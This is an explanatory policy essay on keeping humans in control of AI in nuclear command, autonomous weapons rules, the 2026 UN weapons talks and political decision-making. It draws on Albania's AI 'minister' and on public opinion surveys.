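| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | A statute, but only a statement of policy |
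| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate" human judgement over the use of force | Internal order that binds the Pentagon |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI, by one official's account | None |
| UN weapons conference, November 2026 | Nothing yet | Agreement to work on a text |

### Nuclear weapons

The American wording of 2022 is the broadest. The United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Informing the president includes warning of an attack, so the United States would have to keep a human officer in a role like Petrov's.

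In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't mention the warnings or advice behind that decision. A government could act consistently with the statement even if software alone judged whether missiles were coming and gave the president ten minutes to respond.

A month later, the US defence act for fiscal 2025 made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision sets no penalty. A Senate committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, which was not yet law in early December 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate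 the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software could still choose the targets in a plan that a president approves.

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022, two years before China made its promise in Lima. A country with missile submarines risks relatively little by making such a promise, because the submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate later. Waiting for a person to decide is riskier for a country that could lose its whole arsenal in half an hour, and its rivals can't easily check whether it waits.

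### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese leaders returned to the subject in 2026. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

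The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks recorded this. If Bessent's account is right, the agreement covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires less human control over each, since even an officer who approves a target every minute counts as involved. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to a particular interpretation. The incident channel may do more good in the short term, because it lets the two sides explain an accident before anyone retaliates.

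### "Appropriate" human judgement

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not mention a human in the loop, although people often say that American policy requires one for every weapon. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected this mistake before the policy's last revision.

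Under the directive, a weapon may select and attack targets by itself if three senior officials approve it before full development and three approve it again before troops receive it. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or prompts an operator for instructions if it can't.

Many weapons don't need this review. Supervised automatic systems that defend warships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt too. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines. In an emergency, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews, but not the requirement for appropriate judgement.

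It can be hard to tell whether a weapon is "semi-autonomous". Its operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person still selected the targets, and therefore whether the weapon should have gone through the senior review.

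The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition either. The United States told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right amount of human judgement varies with the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a drone over a village need different rules. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from its 2012 directive without clarifying it. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell which weapons would break the rule.

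The details above come from the directive's 2023 text, and some may no longer apply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The memorandum doesn't require a person to approve attacks, but it makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use. According to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, this keeps accountability inside the chain of command and away from outside regulators. The memorandum also defines that chain as a "succession of individuals". Read literally, this reserves command for people, though the drafters may not have been thinking about machines.

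The Senate draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The supervision requirement could matter more than the word "appropriate", because nobody can supervise a drone once jamming has cut its radio link. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and assigns the job of checking them to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

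### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Many governments and campaigners wanted a rule requiring meaningful human control, while the United States preferred to speak of judgement. The wording in the draft rules became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two and lets the amount vary. This meant giving up a single minimum for every weapon, but one would have been hard to write. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites a joint statement from September 2025 in which 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating.

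The next step needed consensus, and 2026 went badly for supporters of a treaty. In September the expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026) calls heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Most states at the November review conference in Geneva still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties.

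Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" was among the proposed alternatives to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included wording to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

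A consensus rule makes proposals likely to fail even without determined opponents. If each of 128 governments had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could instead negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers rejected might also lose members that feared an attack.

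Existing law binds most states but does not specify who must fire a weapon. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Lawyers generally take this phrase to mean people. On that reading, the legal duty stays with humans, who may use a machine if they can still fulfil that duty.

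### Reasons that depend on results

Governments usually defend rules that reserve decisions for humans by saying that machines make mistakes or might escalate a conflict. Both reasons could stop applying. For example, if the software becomes reliable enough, a minister who objected only to its unreliability will no longer have an argument for the rule.

Ramos (2026) argues from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People* that software won't become reliable enough for close ground combat. In August 2009, Ramos led an American Ranger platoon that had been fighting for twenty hours in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and snipers and a machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

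Ramos accepts that AI might have spotted a contradiction in the reports, and that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. But in a ruined street, a figure at a window could be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle, and Ramos says AI "computes; it does not judge". This is plausible for today's weapons, but it is much harder to show that better models could never tell the two figures apart. The essay's own example gives the argument little support, because it describes a human who had excellent information and still chose wrongly. The example better supports an argument about responsibility, since Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

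The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposing case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that people are dangerous decision-makers and that keeping them in that role leads to more deaths. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He claimed that engineers might be able to build robots that behaved better than people, not that existing robots would.

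Suppose that in 10,000 attacks people would wrongly kill 400 civilians and a machine would wrongly kill 100. Requiring people to make the decisions would then lead to 300 more civilian deaths. However, every copy of the machine shares the same faults. If one hidden fault could kill another 20,000 people before anybody stopped it, the machine would still save lives on average if the chance of that fault was below 1.5%. Armies could estimate the ordinary error rate from tests, but they would struggle to tell a 1% chance of disaster from a 3% chance.

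Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for frequent decisions with quick feedback, such as intercepting missiles, where a human check may let more missiles through. It is much weaker for starting a war or using nuclear weapons, because there have been too few such decisions to show that a machine makes them better.

### Accountability and dignity

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death. Accountability is valuable partly because fear of a court makes officers careful, and a machine that was careful anyway wouldn't need that fear. But a mother whose son died in a mistaken strike also has a claim to an explanation from somebody who could have chosen differently, and a lower error rate doesn't satisfy that claim.

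Holding a human accountable for a death doesn't necessarily require a human to approve each shot. An officer who decided where and when a drone could operate and what it could target may be better able to answer for a death than one who approved a shot after ten seconds.

The dignity argument is that machines should not decide to kill people, even if they obey the law. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, made this argument in a 2013 report. On this view, a person facing death is owed consideration by someone who understands what a life is and could decide to spare it.

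Critics reply that soldiers rarely consider each person they kill. A gunner who shells a wood twenty kilometres away considers none of the people in it, yet most governments don't call artillery an affront to dignity. A villager might also choose a machine for the local checkpoint if told that it would wrongly kill one person and soldiers would wrongly kill three. Heyns's defenders can answer that the gunner at least decided to kill whoever was there, and that an army shouldn't make the villager's choice for them. The dignity argument seems to me stronger for a weapon that picks out individuals than for one that strikes an area, but it doesn't obviously outweigh the two lives the machine would save.

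The argument from dignity does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, which suggests that a rule might distinguish weapons that target people from those that target objects. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for limits on the rest. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction by exempting defensive systems that fire only at objects.

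### Leaders whom citizens can remove

A third argument that doesn't depend on results is that citizens can reasonably want political decisions to be made by people they can question and vote out, even if someone else would govern better. A brilliant foreign general could run many countries' wars better than their own governments do, but few voters would accept the general as their ruler.

Democracies let unelected officials, such as judges and central bankers, make important decisions. These officials work under laws that a parliament can change, and they have to give reasons. Software could work under similar limits if elected politicians could overrule it and switch it off. The objection that nobody elected a machine therefore rules out giving it final authority more clearly than it rules out giving it a task. Politicians must also be able to use their power to overrule the software in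 practice, and they would have very little of that power if switching off planning software meant losing a war.

The argument applies only to citizens who can remove their own leaders, so it doesn't help the subjects of a dictator. It doesn't help people on the other side of a war either, because they can't vote out the leaders who attack them, whether a machine or a president chose the targets. They have to rely on the law and on the arguments from accountability and dignity.

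### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption, a long-standing problem in Albania and an obstacle to joining the European Union.

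Legally, Diella was not a minister. Albania's constitution reserves that office for people eligible for parliament, who must be adult citizens. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so he would have to answer for it if Diella awarded a contract to the wrong company. Diella addressed parliament in a video that month, using the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, while opposition members protested and called the appointment unconstitutional.

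In December 2025 a court placed the director of the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated allegations that they had rigged tenders. The allegations were unproven and concerned the officials rather than the software's decisions, but they exposed a weakness in the plan. Someone who wants to steer a contract can write the tender's requirements to suit one company, and software that scores the bids accurately will then choose that company. Bisha later went to court over the use of her face.

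Diella is a better test of what a government can delegate than of whether a machine can govern well. Rama could give the software a title and some of a minister's work, but the legal responsibility stayed with him. That protects voters, who can remove him, only if he or his officials understand the software well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Finding out whether Diella reduced corruption would require comparing tenders it decided with similar ones that officials decided.

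### What the public accepts

Public support for AI in politics depends heavily on the question asked. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey, 51% favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of British respondents were opposed. Some supporters were probably expressing dissatisfaction with politicians. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so most respondents had never used anything like a current model.

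Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, ran an experiment in which 572 people in Germany judged different ways of setting the EU's budget. Respondents considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, the most democratic. They rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians worked with an algorithm. When the algorithm decided alone, they tended to consider the decision illegitimate.

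Opposition to autonomous weapons also rests partly on principle. In a 28-country Ipsos survey, which the campaign Stop Killer Robots commissioned and published in 2021, 61% opposed their use and 21% supported it. Among the opponents, 66% said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. These views may not be firm. In an independent experiment, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he told them that the weapons would protect American troops.
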